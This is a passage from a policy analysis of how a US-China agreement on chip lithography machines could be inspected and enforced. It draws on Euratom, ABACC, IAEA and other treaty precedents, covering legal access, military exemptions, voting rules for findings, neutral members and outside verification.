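The treaty leaves the details of record-keeping to a regulation that the European Commission writes and the Council of member governments approves. The regulation binds companies without any national legislation. The current version, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (European Commission, 2025), replaced rules from 2005 and came into force on 6 July 2025 (Agence Europe, *New Euratom safeguards regulation will enter into force on 6 July*, 2025). The old rules had worked, but the European Commission (2025) said they had become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed.

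The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes the proposal's main changes. Companies building complex plants would have to discuss safeguards at the design stage. Operators would submit declarations electronically and give inspectors an up-to-date inventory on request, with exceptions for users of small amounts. The proposal would also extend the rules to companies that hold or trade items other than nuclear material, if Euratom's agreements with foreign suppliers cover those items.

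Designing safeguards in from the start would suit chip plants well, because a company could install log recorders and mounting points for seals before production began instead of stopping an expensive machine later. But the European revision has been slow. The European Commission finished evaluating the old rules in 2022, and VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, lists some of the new reporting forms as applying only from October 2028. A lithography inspectorate that needed six years to change its forms would not keep up with changes in the machines.

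Article 85 lets the Council change the inspection procedures by unanimous vote, which is quicker than having national parliaments ratify a new treaty. Södersten found that the Council had never used this power. A similar clause would be useful between the United States and China, but either country could veto any change.

### Military plants

Article 84 of the Euratom treaty bars Euratom's inspectors from applying safeguards to material during special processing for defence purposes, or afterwards if the military stores it at one of its establishments under an operational plan. In a 2005 case about Jason, a British naval reactor, the Court of Justice went further and held that the treaty did not cover military uses of nuclear energy at all. The advocate general, who advises the Court, had argued that the treaty exempted only the material described in Article 84.

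A broad exemption for military work would seriously weaken a lithography agreement. The same machine can print processors for civilian data centres and chips for the armed forces, so either government could put a plant beyond inspection by giving it some military work. An agreement would therefore have to identify each exempt machine and limit how many there are.

The Argentine-Brazilian system is more open to military inspection. In his mid-1990s talk *ABACC*, Marzo said that the agency's safeguards covered all of Brazil's military nuclear activities, including the enrichment plant on a naval base. He admitted that military secrecy and other installations on the base caused many practical difficulties.

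The 1991 agreement between Argentina and Brazil, published by the United Nations, suspends inspections and access to records for nuclear material while it is propelling a submarine or another vehicle. ABACC still registers the total quantity and composition of this material, and normal procedures resume when the military use ends.

This arrangement could work for lithography machines at defence plants. Inspectors would record each machine's serial number, model and location and seal it against upgrades, but would not read the logs of what it printed. The two governments would at least know how many machines were outside normal inspection. They could not rule out secret commercial use of those machines, but they could calculate the most the machines could produce, as with any others.

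### ABACC's access without a court

ABACC's agreement with Brazil's Nuclear Energy Commission and the operator of the naval enrichment plant limits delays to unannounced inspections there to two hours. The operator has a list of authorised inspectors. A national inspector can join the ABACC team if he arrives in time, but otherwise the team goes ahead without him. On paper, this is faster than Euratom's three-day court procedure, but it relies on the operator keeping to the agreement.

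Marzo described a case in which ABACC's inspectors found an anomaly and the operator refused their request for more information. The inspectors returned to Rio and reported that they could reach no conclusion about the facility. The officers evaluating the inspection told the Secretary, who faxed all four members of the ABACC Commission. One member, from the foreign ministry of the country concerned, informed his minister, who told the president. The president then asked the officials responsible to provide the information.

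ABACC was able to complete the inspection a week later. Marzo said such a problem took only two or three days to go up the chain, whereas the IAEA's governing board might not meet for three months. He did not name the country or the plant, so his account is difficult to check, but the route he described is close to the one in the 1991 agreement. Under that agreement, the secretariat must immediately report discrepancies to the ABACC Commission, which informs the country concerned, and that country must correct the problem.

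The agreement provides no sanctions against companies and gives ABACC no court that could force a plant to open. The two countries must settle disagreements about what the text means through diplomacy. The refusal case ended well because a president wanted it to. The Chinese government could probably get a log from SMIC just as quickly if it chose to. An American president would have less control over Intel, which could challenge a demand in court, so the same procedure would work differently in the two countries.

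ABACC had no automatic right to inspect an unfinished reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires that Argentina had abandoned, because the site held no nuclear material. It asked for access anyway, and its inspectors confirmed that work had stopped and that parts of the plant had already been dismantled. Asked at the talk whether ABACC could also follow up press reports, Marzo said he could not point to a provision that gave it the right, but was sure that a well-argued request would succeed. The United States and China could not rely on such goodwill, so they would need to include the right to visit undeclared sites in their agreement.

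They would also have to protect what inspectors learned. Under the 1991 agreement, ABACC's staff and inspectors must keep industrial and commercial information confidential, even after they leave. Each country punishes its own nationals for breaking this rule, wherever the breach took place. The same arrangement would offer the United States and China little reassurance, since an American inspector who copied SMIC's process data, for example, would face prosecution only in the United States. Chipmakers in both countries would have more protection if inspectors could examine logs on site but not take copies home.

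### The centrifuge factory

At the same talk, in 1996, someone asked Marzo whether the IAEA could inspect a factory that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He thought Argentina and Brazil would refuse because the factory would never hold nuclear material, but that they might consider a request to visit an enrichment plant under construction, because it would eventually hold some.

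Marzo was giving his opinion about a possible IAEA request, and the two governments had not announced a formal policy. But his distinction follows from the way nuclear safeguards work. Inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and they inspect the equipment that handles these materials mainly to make sure none goes missing. Euratom inspectors likewise have access to equipment only as far as they need it to account for nuclear material. Article 78 would not require a company that makes centrifuges but holds no uranium to declare its factory.

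Inspectors checking a lithography agreement should count the machines themselves. If they could visit chip plants but not the factories that build the machines, a government could send undeclared machines to a secret plant. The inspectors would find nothing wrong at the declared plants, because those machines would never have been there. ASML's records would reduce this risk for its own machines but not for Chinese-made ones.

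Nuclear inspectors have partly closed the same gap. After the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997, which states can choose to sign. Södersten notes that it extends safeguards to some manufacturing and to exports of certain equipment. This shows that many governments can accept some scrutiny of factories. However, a lithography factory holds the designs its competitors most want, so inspectors would need to count finished machines at the gate without seeing how workers assembled them.

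### What American law would allow

In the United States, a government inspector generally needs either the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a private business. The Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). The Court has allowed exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and firearms sales, but chipmaking does not clearly qualify.

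The best precedent for admitting foreign inspectors is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Congress set the American rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. US officials first ask the plant's owner for consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection of a declared plant, the officials can get an administrative warrant from a federal magistrate judge, but they must show that the inspection follows a general plan based on neutral criteria.

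Challenge inspections, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, must meet a higher standard. If the owner refuses, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a violation. The Act also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it prohibits sending samples abroad for analysis.

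Routine lithography inspections could follow this model fairly easily. A plan to visit every declared machine twice a year, with a few extra visits chosen at random, would provide neutral criteria. Judges can consider warrant applications without telling the company, so visits could still be unannounced. But US officials would have to apply for the warrants, and Beijing might worry that they would warn Intel. Officials could reduce this risk by obtaining warrants for several plants at once, so that nobody outside the inspectorate knew which one it would visit.

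Visits to suspected secret plants would be much harder. The evidence for probable cause would often come from Chinese intelligence, which Beijing would be reluctant to show to an American judge. The President could also block a visit under his national security exception, and he would have many reasons to do so at advanced chip plants. China would surely demand the same exception.

A ruling from an international court would not solve this problem. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts did not have to enforce an International Court of Justice judgment requiring the United States to review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners. The justices agreed that the judgment created an international obligation, but Congress had not made it part of domestic law. A Euratom-style order to open an Intel plant would have the same weakness. Judgments from other countries'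 courts would not help much either, since US state laws on recognising foreign money judgments generally exclude fines and other penalties.

Congress could pass a law giving legal force to the decisions of a joint inspectorate or court. It has done something similar in trade. Under successive agreements with Canada, panels of experts from the two countries can replace American courts in reviewing certain import duties, and their decisions bind the US agencies that set the duties. But these panels review government decisions and cannot search or punish a company. Even with a new law, the inspectorate would have to respect the Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override it. Congress could also repeal the law.

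In the most realistic American version, therefore, the inspectorate would request entry, and US officials would obtain a warrant if the company objected. An American agency would receive the inspectorate's evidence and impose any penalties, which the company could appeal in an American court. Congress could reduce the need for warrants by making consent to inspection a condition of subsidies for chip plants, though companies might challenge a condition that went too far.

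### What Chinese law would allow

A Chinese company has less power than an American one to resist its government, so the main obstacle to inspection in China is the state's position. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. This ban would cover an exposure log stored in Shanghai if the authorities treated the inspectorate as a foreign enforcement body. China would then have to change the law or give standing approval for the inspections.

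Beijing's statements about sovereignty suggest that it would rather approve requests one by one. When it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, China supported verification but objected to countries using it to spy or otherwise infringe Chinese sovereignty. In 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea as null and void. Xi put sovereign equality first among the principles of the Global Governance Initiative he proposed in September 2025. A court that could order Chinese officials to open a plant within three days would be hard to reconcile with these positions.

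However, China accepts outside inspectors when it has agreed to the arrangements. Chemical weapons inspectors visit its plants, and the IAEA applies safeguards at some of its civil nuclear sites. A dispute over company audits is a closer comparison. For years, Chinese authorities prevented the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. A 2020 US law put those companies at risk of removal from American stock exchanges.

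In August 2022 the regulator reached an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. That autumn its inspectors spent several weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two audit firms, one from mainland China and one from Hong Kong. In December it announced that it had received complete access for the first time. The case shows that American officials can examine sensitive Chinese records if Beijing has a strong enough reason to allow it. But the inspections took place in Hong Kong under an agreement with Chinese ministries, and the records did not include designs for advanced chips.

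A lithography agreement could offer a similar incentive by making access to machines or maintenance depend on inspections. In China, as in the United States, companies' duty to admit inspectors would come from domestic law, and a Chinese ministry would order the plant to let them in. The system would therefore be closer to ABACC than to Euratom. Its main safeguard against obstruction would be a treaty deadline for arranging entry. A government that missed the deadline would be in breach, whatever reason the company gave.

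### Leaving the agreement

Legal powers over a site last only as long as the country remains a member. Euratom's treaty had no exit clause until 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect and extended the European Union's withdrawal procedure to Euratom. A state can now leave without giving a reason, and its membership ends two years after it gives notice unless the two sides agree on a different date.

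Britain gave notice in 2017 and left the European Union and Euratom in January 2020, though Euratom's safeguards continued there until the end of that year. In 2018, Södersten considered it legally possible for Britain to leave the Union and stay in Euratom, but thought a full exit would be better for both sides. Leaving Euratom meant that Britain had to replace a working safeguards system. Before the exit, the UK government explained that Euratom ran the central accounts for all of the country's civil nuclear sites under safeguards.

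The British nuclear regulator took over Euratom's safeguards work in Britain, and Britain bought Euratom's safeguards equipment there under the withdrawal agreement. The process was orderly because Britain wanted safeguards to continue, and the remaining 27 members still had an inspectorate. A body whose only members were the United States and China would end if either left.

Argentina or Brazil could leave ABACC much faster. Under Article XXII of the 1991 agreement, either country can withdraw by sending the other a diplomatic note, and the withdrawal takes effect six months after the note arrives. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, Article XIX allows the other to end it, or suspend all or part of it, and requires that country to notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The article sets no waiting period and does not require an outside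 body to confirm the breach.

Argentina and Brazil have not used either article to leave. Between the United States and China, the breach clause would be the more dangerous of the two, because a government could stop inspections the same day by accusing the other of a serious violation. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, while the treaty was still in force. A lithography agreement could require inspections to continue for a fixed period after any such accusation. It could also require copies of past declarations and seal records to be kept outside both countries, so that if one government stopped inspections, the other could still estimate its fleet.

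## How a finding is adopted, and how two equal sides can block it

A government that accuses the other of cheating has a stronger case if a joint inspectorate has already reached the same conclusion. After inspectors leave a plant, officials have to check their report, decide whether it shows a breach, and adopt that decision as a finding. In Euratom, a majority of the European Commission can adopt a finding over the accused state's objections. ABACC's governing body has two members each from Argentina and Brazil, so an accusation against one country can win a majority only if one of that country's own members votes for it.

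### ABACC's route, and its missing voting rule

Böhlke's *O sistema de salvaguardas da Agência Internacional de Energia Atômica* (2022), a book on safeguards for Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine, reprints the 1991 agreement in full. The secretariat's evaluation of an inspection, which Marzo described as conventional safeguards work, needs no vote. If the secretariat finds a discrepancy, the matter goes to the ABACC Commission.

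Under Article XI, the ABACC Commission must report an anomaly to the country concerned, and it must tell both countries if one of them has failed to keep its commitments. This second notice is the closest thing ABACC has to a formal finding against a state. In a lithography agreement, a missing exposure log would be an anomaly, because the plant might still find it or explain the loss.

The agreement has no voting rule for either duty. Article XI lets the ABACC Commission write its own rules of procedure. A majority of its four members is three, so under majority voting a finding would need at least one vote from the accused country. Under unanimity it would need both of that country's votes. If two votes were enough, either country could adopt a finding against the other on its own. A casting vote for the chair would have much the same effect, since a government could wait until it held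 the chair to bring an accusation.

ABACC's history offers little evidence of how its governing body would handle a serious dispute. According to NTI's record of its meetings, the body met about three times a year in the late 2000s, mostly to approve budgets, work plans and inspectors. Its two extraordinary meetings in 2011 were both about the agency's twentieth anniversary celebrations. By Marzo's account, even the refusal that a president settled did not come to a vote.

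Article XVIII leaves disputes about the agreement to diplomacy, but some other nuclear agreements provide for arbitration. Fisher (2023) explains that under the IAEA's older agreements, which cover specific items, any party can send a dispute to an arbitral tribunal, and each party appoints an arbitrator. In the standard agreement used since the 1970s, the state and the IAEA each name one arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chair. If one side appoints nobody within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. A lithography agreement would need a similar rule, because a government could otherwise block a case by not appointing an arbitrator.

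However, the IAEA's arbitration clause does not cover the most important decision, a finding by the agency's board that it cannot verify that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons.

### Euratom's route

Euratom's inspectors report to the European Commission's energy department, which normally starts by asking the operator to explain or correct an error. If officials think the case deserves a sanction, they draft a decision for the 27 commissioners, one from each member state. Adopting it takes 14 votes, a majority of all commissioners. The accused state's commissioner has one vote and no veto. Many decisions are adopted without a vote, because officials circulate the draft and it takes effect if no commissioner objects by the deadline.

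Commissioners also have more freedom than members of the ABACC Commission. European Union law forbids them to take instructions from any government, and the government that nominated a commissioner cannot recall them during the five-year term. ABACC's four commission members are serving officials whose job includes following instructions. The European rules don't fully protect commissioners' independence, since commissioners may hope for another post at home.

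If a company appeals, Article 144 of the Euratom treaty lets the judges change a sanction as well as cancel it. They deliberate in secret and publish a single judgment without dissents, so a government does not learn how the judge it nominated voted. A US-Chinese court could copy this secrecy, but it would protect the judges less. If a court of two Americans and two Chinese announced a finding against China, Beijing would know that at least one of its judges had agreed.

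A large body can help correct individual errors as well as break ties. Suppose one member state accuses another before the European Commission, and each of the 25 commissioners from other states would accept good evidence with a probability of 0.8 and weak evidence with a probability of 0.2. The accuser's commissioner votes yes and the accused state's votes no, so the accusation needs 13 of the other 25 votes. If those 25 decide independently, the Commission adopts the finding 99.96 per cent of the time when the evidence is good and 0.04 per cent when it is weak. These probabilities are invented, and real commissioners would tend to make the same mistakes because they rely on the same briefing, but no single state can decide the outcome.

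The IAEA works in a similar way with higher stakes. Its statute, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), gives each member one vote in the General Conference and requires two-thirds of the members present and voting for the most serious decisions. A 35-member board rules on compliance, and in June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against the resolution, but they held only two of the board's 35 votes.

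### How votes cancel

Two sides with equal votes can deadlock, but they don't have to. The United States and Canada have shared the International Joint Commission, which deals with boundary waters, since the early twentieth century. Each country appoints three commissioners, and a decision needs the agreement of at least four, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Decision by the whole Commission*. The commissioners have rarely divided along national lines. They are supposed to act as one body and not as national delegates, and boards of experts from both countries usually establish the facts before the commissioners decide.

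American and Chinese members would have more reasons to split. Their governments would probably instruct them. They could also honestly disagree, for example about whether repeated exposures in a log came from memory chips or from processors. If a finding automatically ended ASML's servicing of SMIC's machines, a Chinese member would in effect be voting on that penalty, however clear the facts were. And once one side had blocked a finding, the other would be tempted to block the next one in return.

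The effect of a deadlock depends on which decisions need a vote. ABACC's secretariat sends out inspectors without asking the ABACC Commission, and only the Commission could order it to stop, so inspections could continue through a deadlock over a finding. But the Commission also approves the budget and the list of inspectors, and two members who refused to approve either could eventually bring the agency to a halt. A lithography agreement could avoid this by keeping last year's budget and list in force until both sides approved new ones. The European Union has a similar rule that lets it spend one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month if its members fail to agree on a new one.

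Even in a deadlock, the accusing government would know what the inspectors reported, because its two members would have read the report. A breach clause like ABACC's would also let it suspend the agreement without a joint finding. A joint finding would mainly help persuade others. If Washington wanted the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing a Chinese plant, a finding that Chinese members had supported would be far more convincing than an American accusation.

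Washington might not even be able to show the Dutch its evidence. ABACC's confidentiality rule binds the members of the ABACC Commission as well as the inspectors. Under the same rule, American members could know that a log was false and have no right to publish it. An agreement could let each side send a fixed summary to named governments after a deadlock, giving the machine's serial number, declared output and the discrepancy, but no process data. The US-Canadian commission has a simpler version, in which the commissioners on each side report separately to their own government if the commission divides evenly.

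### The same evidence under different voting rules

An example with invented numbers shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose inspectors report that a Chinese plant has falsified its logs, and two American and two Chinese members must decide whether to adopt a finding. Both Americans vote yes. If the evidence is good, each Chinese member independently votes yes with probability *a*.

If all four must agree, both Chinese members have to vote yes, and the chance of adoption is *a*². If three votes are enough, the finding fails only when both Chinese members vote no, so the chance is 1 − (1 − *a*)². If a neutral fifth member joins who accepts good evidence with probability *n*, and the threshold stays at three votes, the finding fails only when that member and both Chinese members vote no, so the chance is 1 − (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*)².

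Suppose each Chinese member votes for a finding against China with probability *a* = 0.1, and the neutral member does so with probability *n* = 0.8. The chance of adoption is 0.01 if all four national members must agree, 0.19 if three of the four must agree, and 0.838 if a neutral fifth member is added and three votes are still enough. The gain depends on keeping the threshold at a simple majority. If four of the five votes were needed, the chance would be 0.154, which is lower than the 0.19 for three votes of four.

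The drawback appears when the evidence is weak. The table shows the results if the Americans still vote yes, each Chinese member votes yes with probability 0.01, and the neutral member votes yes with probability 0.2. It also includes a version in which Beijing orders both its members to vote no regardless of the evidence. The last row has three neutral members who judge independently of one another.

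| Voting rule | Good evidence | Weak evidence | Good evidence, accused side ordered to vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Three of four | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Three of five, one neutral | 0.838 | 0.216 | 0.8 |
| Four of seven, three neutrals | 0.914 | 0.112 | 0.896 |

With one neutral member, about a fifth of weak accusations would succeed. If the United States made 20 accusations and only four rested on good evidence, the body would adopt about seven findings, roughly half of them based on weak evidence. With three neutral members, it would adopt five or six, about a third of them weak. A company that lost its machines to such a finding would have good reason to complain, and its government might leave the agreement.

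If Beijing decides how both Chinese members of a four-member body vote, and allows a yes one time in ten, the chance of adoption is 0.1 whether the rule is unanimity or three votes of four. Under unanimity, that is higher than the chance with independent members. Under three of four it is lower, because it is no longer possible to win over one Chinese member alone.

If the members from both sides always vote as their governments instruct, a single neutral member decides every case. Both governments would then focus their pressure on that person and on the choice of a successor. This is a strong reason to have three neutral members, who would be harder to pressure or bribe than one.

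### Neutral members: the tribunal in The Hague

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal shows that neutral members can work between hostile governments. The two countries created it in January 1981 to decide financial claims between them, as part of the settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. Each country appoints three of its nine members. Those six choose the other three from other countries, and an outside official chooses them if the six cannot agree. Most cases went to panels of one Iranian, one American and a neutral chair, who decided by majority.

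The tribunal has resolved nearly 4,000 claims, and Americans have received more than $2 billion, all while the two governments had no diplomatic relations. Its worst crisis came in September 1984, when two Iranian judges physically attacked a neutral Swedish colleague, Nils Mångård. Work stopped for months and resumed after Iran replaced the two men. Iran has also challenged the impartiality of several neutral members.

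Money is a large part of the explanation. The 1981 settlement set aside $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets in an account that paid successful American claimants, so Iran could not avoid an award by refusing to pay. No such account would back a lithography finding unless the two governments deposited something in advance. The tribunal also dealt mostly with old contracts and lost property, while a finding about SMIC would affect a current contest over military and economic power.

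Neutral chairs on the tribunal still needed a second vote. American members sometimes joined awards they considered too small, and wrote that they did so to form a majority. Members can compromise on the size of an award, but a finding on whether a plant complied leaves less room for compromise. They could still compromise on the wording, for instance by finding that a record was false without finding that the government had ordered the falsification.

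The neutral members would also be hard to choose. Dutch and Japanese experts know the machines best, but their governments license the exports and their companies sell the machines. Rival powers have objected to the very idea of neutral officials, as Moscow did in 1961 when it demanded a three-man council with vetoes in place of a single neutral administrator for test-ban inspections. An agreement should therefore name an outside official to appoint the neutral members if the two governments cannot agree within about a month.

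### Equal blocs: Korea after 1953

The Korean armistice, which American and Chinese commanders signed in July 1953, created a joint supervisory body called the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. Its four members were Sweden and Switzerland, nominated by the American-led United Nations Command, and Poland and Czechoslovakia, nominated by the North Korean and Chinese side. None of the four had fought in the war, but Poland and Czechoslovakia were communist states allied with the Soviet Union.

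Their task was similar to counting lithography machines. Neither side could bring additional weapons into Korea, but each could replace worn-out ones piece for piece through five ports of entry. Inspection teams with equal numbers from each pair of countries watched the ports. They could also investigate reported violations elsewhere at the request of the two sides' joint armistice commission or the senior member from either side.

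The supervisors soon divided. The Swedish and Swiss members complained that their teams could not inspect effectively in the North, while the Polish and Czechoslovak members defended the northern side and accused the southern one. Each military command also accused the other of bringing in forbidden weapons, but the four members could not agree on what had happened. In 1956 the United Nations Command ended the inspections in the South, and the teams in the North left as well. In 1957 the Command announced that it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea.

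Equal numbers were one cause of this failure, but the teams were also small, and the North could bring in weapons away from the five ports. Still, the case is a serious warning against a body in which Washington and Beijing each pick half of the neutral members. Such members are likely to vote with the government that chose them, so the body would have the same problem as one made up of Americans and Chinese.

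The armistice also created the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, which took charge of prisoners who refused to go home. It consisted of the same four countries plus India, which chaired it and provided the troops, and it decided by majority. When the members split over how the process had gone, India joined Poland and Czechoslovakia in a majority report, and Sweden and Switzerland wrote their own. The fifth vote prevented a deadlock but did not make everyone accept the result. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, distrusted India so much that he would not let its troops cross his territory, so American helicopters had to fly them to the demilitarised zone.

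### Inspections that go ahead unless members stop them

A governing body can also avoid deadlock by letting a step go ahead unless enough members vote against it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for challenge inspections. When one member state asks for an inspection in another, the 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of all members, or 31 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state can take part in the decision.

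No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997, although the rules make one easy to request and several governments have publicly accused others of violations. A request could reveal intelligence sources, invite retaliation, and embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing. The accused state can also delay full access for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, which is enough time to remove some evidence. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but this is hard to know.

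The United States and China, with only two seats each, could not copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's safeguard against abusive inspection requests. If neither the accuser nor the accused voted, as in that convention's council, nobody would be left to vote. If both voted and stopping an inspection took three of the four votes, the accuser's two members could always prevent that. Each country could then send inspectors into any plant in the other, including Intel's. A yearly quota for each side would limit the abuse. Five challenge inspections a year, for example, would make cheating risky but would be too few to watch a competitor's factory closely.

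China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, accepting that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. But in the negotiations on the 1996 nuclear test ban, it insisted that on-site inspections should need approval, and the negotiators settled on requiring 30 of 51 votes. That rule has never been tested because the treaty has not entered into force. Beijing would probably also prefer to approve each challenge inspection of a chip plant, which would let it refuse all of them.

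Even if nobody can block an inspection, the two sides may deadlock over what it found. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a conclusion that a state has violated the treaty needs a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, a panel's ruling has taken effect by default since 1995, unless one side appeals or every member, including the country that won, votes to reject it. The United States and China have both lost cases under this rule and often complied, at least in part.

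Any WTO member could block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear appeals. In September 2020 a panel ruled for China that some of President Trump's tariffs broke the rules. The United States appealed, and because no one could hear the appeal, the ruling never took effect. A lithography agreement could prevent this by extending each judge's term until a successor takes over.

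### Penalties that return unless a vote prevents it

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers applied the same idea to penalties. The United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231, but any country in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, an arrangement negotiators call snapback. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

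France, Germany and Britain used the mechanism on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour (China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria) and nine against. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. The mechanism worked as its designers had intended, and the European Union and the United States treated the sanctions as binding.

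Iran, Russia and China called the move legally void. They argued that the three European countries had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their commitments to Iran after the United States left the deal in 2018. The Europeans replied that they had begun the procedure in 2020 and that Iran had exceeded its limits on enriched uranium for years. China had voted for Resolution 2231 in 2015 but refused to recognise the result ten years later. Since China buys most of Iran's oil exports, its refusal considerably weakened the sanctions.

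The United States had tried to trigger snapback itself in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected that it no longer had the right, and the Council took no action. Widespread objection from members thus gave the Council an informal way to reject an improper notice. A body with only American and Chinese members would have no other members to object, and each side would insist that its own notice was valid.

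In a lithography agreement, snapback might mean that ASML's licence to service Chinese machines lapsed 30 days after a notice unless both governments agreed to continue it. Washington could then end the servicing at any time by sending a notice and voting no. To prevent that, a neutral official could have a few days to check whether the notice met conditions the two governments had fixed in advance, such as including an inspectors' report and showing that the plant had been given a chance to answer. The official would not decide whether the plant had cheated, which might make the role easier for both governments to accept.

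## Outside checks and whether the findings are believed

Even a finding that both sides adopt may not convince anyone else. Argentina and Brazil could in theory agree to overlook each other's violations, and so could the member states of Euratom. ABACC (2025) counts itself and Euratom as the world's only two regional safeguards systems. The IAEA checks the work of both and draws its own conclusions. The United States and China would have no such outside check, because no international body inspects chip plants.

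### The charge that Europe was inspecting itself

In a 1958 agreement, the United States let Euratom check what happened to American nuclear fuel in Europe, although it insisted on inspecting most other customers itself. Critics called this self-inspection, an objection almost as old as Euratom's inspectorate. The complaint returned in the 1960s, when governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. The Soviet Union did not want West Germany's partners vouching for that country. The Euratom states saw no need for a second set of inspectors and worried that foreigners would learn industrial secrets.

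The Soviet objection applied even if every inspector was honest. A Dutch official might inspect a German plant thoroughly, but Moscow could not see the work and knew that the member states all wanted their nuclear industry to look clean.

As a compromise, the NPT lets states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA as a group. Seven Euratom members without nuclear weapons signed one in 1973, and it came into force in 1977. Under Article 3 of the agreement (*Agreement between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark*, from the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv), the IAEA verifies the findings of Euratom's system. The IAEA must take independent measurements but also take account of how effective Euratom's system is. Under Article 4, all parties must avoid unnecessary duplication.

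For years the two inspectorates disagreed over how much of the work the IAEA's inspectors should do themselves and how much they should only watch. At some plants, teams from both did the same work side by side. In April 1992, 15 years after the agreement entered into force, they adopted the New Partnership Approach, whose main rule was "one job, one person". An inspector from either body could do a routine task for both, and the two bodies shared instruments, while the IAEA kept enough checks of its own to reach a separate conclusion.

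### Two teams in one small laboratory

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement in December 1991, five months after the treaty that created ABACC. The request to negotiate it surprised the technical staff, who had designed their common accounting system around an older type of IAEA agreement. They had to redo the system, and plant operators had to change their record-keeping. Brazil's Congress took about two years to approve the agreement, which came into force in March 1994. Marzo thought the delay was useful because it gave ABACC time to prepare.

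The Centre for International Law's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) reproduces the text, which follows Euratom's closely. The clause on verifying findings is almost the same, but refers to the Argentine-Brazilian system instead of Euratom's. A protocol also requires ABACC and the IAEA to each reach independent conclusions, work jointly where feasible and avoid unnecessary duplication.

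Under the protocol, ABACC keeps the central accounts, reports changes to the IAEA every month and sends it a report on every inspection. When both agencies want samples, they take them together from the same randomly selected items. The IAEA takes ABACC's visits into account when deciding how often to make its own. The agreed workload applies only while ABACC keeps inspecting and reporting as promised.

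Marzo told his 1996 audience that staying independent conflicted with avoiding duplication in daily work. Five or six inspectors from the IAEA and ABACC sometimes visited a very small laboratory that held only a few kilograms of material, perhaps just natural uranium. Each body put its own seal on the same item. The IAEA's inspectors brought their own multi-channel analysers, which identify nuclear material by its radiation, and declined to use ABACC's to stay independent, but they borrowed ABACC's when their own broke.

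Marzo blamed the IAEA's resistance on its difficult 25 years with Euratom. He was an ABACC officer, though, and the IAEA had good reasons for caution. If both teams relied on an instrument that ABACC had calibrated wrongly, both would get the same wrong answer. The IAEA had also learned from South Africa, which revealed, while inspectors were checking its first declaration, that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. In Argentina and Brazil, the IAEA had nearly finished measuring the declared material by March 1995, but more than a year later it was still checking whether the declarations were complete.

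Coordination between ABACC and the IAEA improved slowly. By 1996 they were negotiating guidelines on electronic seals that both could read, but the guidelines were so weak that Marzo compared them to sugar water. According to NTI, the two bodies later discussed remote monitoring and short-notice random inspections, and in 2019 they jointly trained ABACC's inspectors to carry out such inspections. ABACC has attended IAEA board meetings as an observer since 2011.

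The protocol requires a liaison committee of all four parties to meet at least once a year. By NTI's count, however, the committee held its ninth meeting in June 2003 and its tenth in December 2008. The twenty-third was in October 2025, according to ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23° Reunión del Comité de Enlace* (2025), so the committee has met more often since 2008, though still not every year.

A lithography agreement could avoid much of this friction by having an outside body recheck only a random sample. Suppose a joint inspectorate had approved the records of all 343 immersion machines in the latest estimate for China, and 20 of those records were false. A random sample of 34 machines would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. If only five were false, the chance would fall to about 41 per cent. Two inspectors spending a day on each sampled machine would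 need 68 inspector-days on site, compared with 1,372 for the inspectorate's own visits.

This assumes that a recheck always exposes a false record, so the outside team would need its own instruments and direct access to the sealed log. A ban on taking logs home could also apply to this team. The Quadripartite Agreement has a similar rule for sensitive design information, which the IAEA must be prepared to examine on the state's or ABACC's premises. A sample of any size would still leave out undeclared machines.

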